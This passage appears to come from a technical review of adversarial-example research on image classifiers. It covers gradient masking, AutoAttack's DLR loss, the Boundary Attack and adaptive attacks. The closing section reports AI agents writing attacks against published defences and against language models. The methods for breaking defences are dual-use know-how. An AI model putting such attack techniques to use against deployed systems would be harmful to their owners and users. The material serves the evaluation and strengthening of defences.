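Sehwag and colleagues also used the method on a VGG-16 that had received only ordinary training and had 0% accuracy under PGD. Removing half of its weights and leaving the others unchanged raised its accuracy under the same attack to 43.5%. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore make a network much more robust, but they used adversarial examples to make that choice, so the result does not suggest that ordinary pruning would have the same effect.

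### Combining several kinds of compression

In *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019) combined pruning, quantisation and factorisation in a single min-max problem. Factorisation replaces a large matrix with a product of matrices that need fewer numbers. If every row of a 100 by 100 matrix is a multiple of the same row, for example, 200 numbers are enough to describe its 10,000 entries. Gui and colleagues write each layer's weights as

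W = UV + C

where C corrects individual entries that the product UV does not capture. They minimise the adversarial loss while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in U, V and C across all layers. With b-bit quantisation, each matrix can also contain at most 2ᵇ different nonzero values. The optimisation alternates between finding adversarial examples, updating the sparse weights and grouping them into shared values.

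The joint method was tested on a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10, using PGD at 8/255. When the compressed network had 0.5% as many nonzero values as the original had weights, stored at 32 bits, accuracy was 75.69% without an attack and 48.75% under PGD. Adversarial training followed by standard pruning and retraining gave 72.96% and 45.69% at the same size. Reducing the joint method's values to 8 bits lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 74.86% and 48.10%. With only 0.1% as many values, accuracy at 32 bits fell to 56.78% and 36.08%.

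The original network takes up 85 megabytes. Storing 0.5% as many values at 8 bits each would take up only about 0.1 megabytes, not counting the positions of the nonzero values, which a real device would also have to store. The attack was fairly weak because it used the same seven-step PGD as the training. A stronger attack would probably lower the reported robustness.

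## Tests that show whether a defence only hides gradients

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because something stops the attack from working on that network. After a small change to JSMA had been enough to defeat distillation, Carlini and Wagner urged designers to find out why an attack fails before trusting a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later listed five warning signs of masked gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*:

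- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

A working white-box attack should not produce any of these results. For example, an attacker who has the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit on how much they can change the image can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck.

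The paper examined nine defences from a 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them, including stochastic activation pruning, relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, and its designers had already run all the checks on the list.

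### The warning signs on a distilled network

Defensive distillation shows the second sign, since Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute model.

Defensive distillation also shows the third sign of hidden gradients, which is that attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, attacked a distilled network with 100 test images. Its accuracy was 95% under a standard attack and 99% under AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. When they removed the limit on the size of the change, both attacks still failed on all ten images tested. Under the original limit, computing the loss from the logits instead of the softmax reduced accuracy to 1%.

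Simple arithmetic would also have shown that the 95% was too high. For MNIST networks, apparently including this one, each pixel could change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. The network has to assign that square to one class, so only digits of that class could withstand every allowed change. True robust accuracy therefore cannot be much above 10%.

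The fifth sign appears when every component of the gradient rounds to zero, because the fast gradient sign method then returns the original image however large the perturbation limit is.

The other two signs would probably not have appeared. When the gradient is zero, neither an iterative attack nor a single-step attack changes the image, so neither outperforms the other. Katzir and Elovici's untargeted attacks, both iterative and single-step, failed on most images. Random sampling would probably find few adversarial examples too, because even undefended networks withstand random noise fairly well. Athalye and his co-authors warn that their list may not cover every case of masking.

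Pintor and colleagues added a more direct check, computing the gradient for a few images before running any attack to see whether it is zero or causes an error. The distilled network failed immediately. But the check can miss partial rounding, which leaves a nonzero gradient that may point the wrong way.

A warning sign also does not show how much a defence's robustness has been overstated. Pintor and colleagues tested six recently published robust classifiers using attacks with no limit on perturbation size, and the attacks failed on at least two of ten images for each classifier. The researchers called all six evaluations unreliable. The attacks had evidently got stuck, but their failure does not show how far a better attack would reduce accuracy within the normal perturbation limit.

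### An attack that needs only the network's answers

Testers can use an attack that doesn't need gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted class. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image in small, partly random steps. It keeps a step only if the image is still misclassified. The size of the logits cannot affect this attack, because it never uses them.

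The Boundary Attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks both with and without distillation, while the fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks. Distillation raised the median change the Boundary Attack needed, converted to L2 distance, from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues describe the changes for distilled and undistilled networks as fairly similar in size, but on CIFAR-10 the distance to the adversarial image was about 52% greater for the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner's attack and EAD had also needed larger changes, but both rely on the same logit objective. The Boundary Attack does not use that objective, so its result suggests that distillation moved the decision boundary somewhat further from the images. The practical benefit is still tiny, because a distance of 0.20 typically changes each colour value by less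 than one brightness level.

The main drawback of the Boundary Attack is the amount of computation it needs. On a ResNet-50, it ran the network about 1.2 million times per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about 16,000 runs and the same number of gradient calculations.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Multiplying an undefended network's logits by 100 can stop a cross-entropy attack without changing the network's predictions, so a fair test should give both versions the same robustness score.

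Croce and Hein designed a loss with this property for AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the ratio does not change. Adding the same number to every logit does not change it either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits.

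If the logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, because −(400 − 200)/(400 − 0) is also −0.5. If an attack changes the original logits to 2, 3 and 0, the loss becomes −(2 − 3)/(3 − 0) ≈ 0.33. A positive loss means the network's answer is wrong.

An attack also needs a usable slope. Take the pixel from the first section, which lowers the first logit at a rate of 3, raises the second at a rate of 2 and does not affect the third. Multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies these rates by 100:

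| Loss | Slope, logits 4, 2 and 0 | Slope, logits 400, 200 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.63 | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁵, zero in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Second logit minus first | 5 | 500 |
| DLR | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The difference between two logits also avoids the vanishing gradient, but its gradient still depends on the logits' scale. In Croce and Hein's comparison of attacks on individual networks, accuracy under attacks using this loss was up to 21 points higher than under those using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

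The attack's loss function can completely change the result of a test. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy and 0% under AutoPGD with a targeted form of DLR. For Pintor and colleagues' distilled network, the figures were 99% and 0%.

AutoAttack uses the targeted form, which compares the correct class with a chosen target t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

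The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit because, without it, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, since the numerator and denominator would be equal. AutoAttack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes as targets. This lowered accuracy more than the untargeted form on 35 of 36 networks for colour photographs, in one case from 48.41% to 35.93%.

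The basic form of DLR needs at least three classes, so it cannot test a two-class malware detector. DLR can also fail when the logits are almost equal, because its denominator is then close to zero. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in a network that gives nearly the same score to every class when an image is unlike its training data. The network's accuracy was 20% under an attack using DLR and 2% under one using cross-entropy.

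### What the other attacks in AutoAttack add

AutoAttack therefore runs AutoPGD with both losses, once with cross-entropy and once for each DLR target. It also runs FAB, which uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries per image, trying random changes and using the output scores to decide which to keep. An image counts as correctly classified only if all the attacks fail on it.

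Square Attack is useful when the gradient exists but gives a poor direction. One CIFAR-10 defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide. Its accuracy with changes of up to 0.031 was:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28 |
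| FAB | 79.28 |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 39.99 |
| AutoPGD, targeted DLR | 32.34 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 |
| All four combined | 18.50 |

The gradient-free attack was the most effective, which is the second warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. Square Attack was also more effective than any gradient attack on eight of nine defended MNIST networks, usually by a few points or less, and tied for first on the ninth.

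Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one network, accuracy was lower than the defence's designers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

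By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests that their designers called adaptive, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked how good these tests were. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most added no robustness over an undefended or baseline network. The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they settled on it before they knew the results.

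The attacks that broke the thirteen defences needed no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and were usually ordinary gradient descent on a better loss. But no single attack would have worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

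One common fault was using a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. An attack on the 2017 revision of defensive distillation has this fault if it ignores the outlier class, which the defence uses to reject images. More steps or better gradients would not help, because the attack would still be optimising the wrong loss.

Pintor and colleagues tested a later defence that also has a rejection class. Its accuracy was 75% under the original attack, which sometimes got trapped in that class. Accuracy fell to 3% when they ran the attack for longer and stopped it from moving images towards rejection. This result is a good reason not to trust tests that ignore the outlier class, although it does not prove that the 2017 revision would fail as badly.

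A fixed set of attacks is also less effective against defences with components that have no derivative. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. AutoPGD could not calculate gradients through the compression, so they ran it on the network without compression and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Accuracy remained at 51% with the cross-entropy loss and 70% with the DLR loss. An attack that approximated the missing derivatives and aimed for more confident errors reduced accuracy to about 1%.

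Later work suggests that adapting an attack to a defence can be at least partly automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that adaptive attacks share many components, and wrote a program that searches for a good combination of them for each defence. They tested it on 24 defences. For ten networks it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the others its attacks were about as strong or slightly stronger. But the program can only combine components that people have given it, so it could still fail against a defence that can only be broken with a technique it lacks.

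### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

In principle, AI agents remove that restriction because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how often they succeed. An ensemble of their strongest agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well on the exercises, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the real defences, so success on exercises is a poor guide to success on research code.

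The benchmark has 24 exercises and 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers. According to a March 2025 preprint by Carlini and colleagues, the agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if it cuts the network's accuracy to less than half its original value. Most of the attacks described above did better than this. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success is not conclusive evidence against a defence, since some of the implementations are simplified.

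In the preprint's tests, the best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its iterative attack on 11. When a defence had masked gradients that led the attack in the wrong direction, the agent never found the right fix. Many other failures were unrelated to security. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

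These attempts cost an average of $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke six of the 51 real defences, and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1, which broke three. That works out at about $4 and $64 per successful attack, not counting the researchers' work in building the agent and preparing the defences. A designer could easily afford to run several agents on a new defence before publishing it. A successful attack would save an expert the trouble of finding one, but a failure would be weak evidence of robustness, because even the best ensemble left 63% of the real defences unbroken.

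Some of the successes may have depended on memorised attacks, because the models' training data could have included the attacks already published against several of the defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

The figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026, because the models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.
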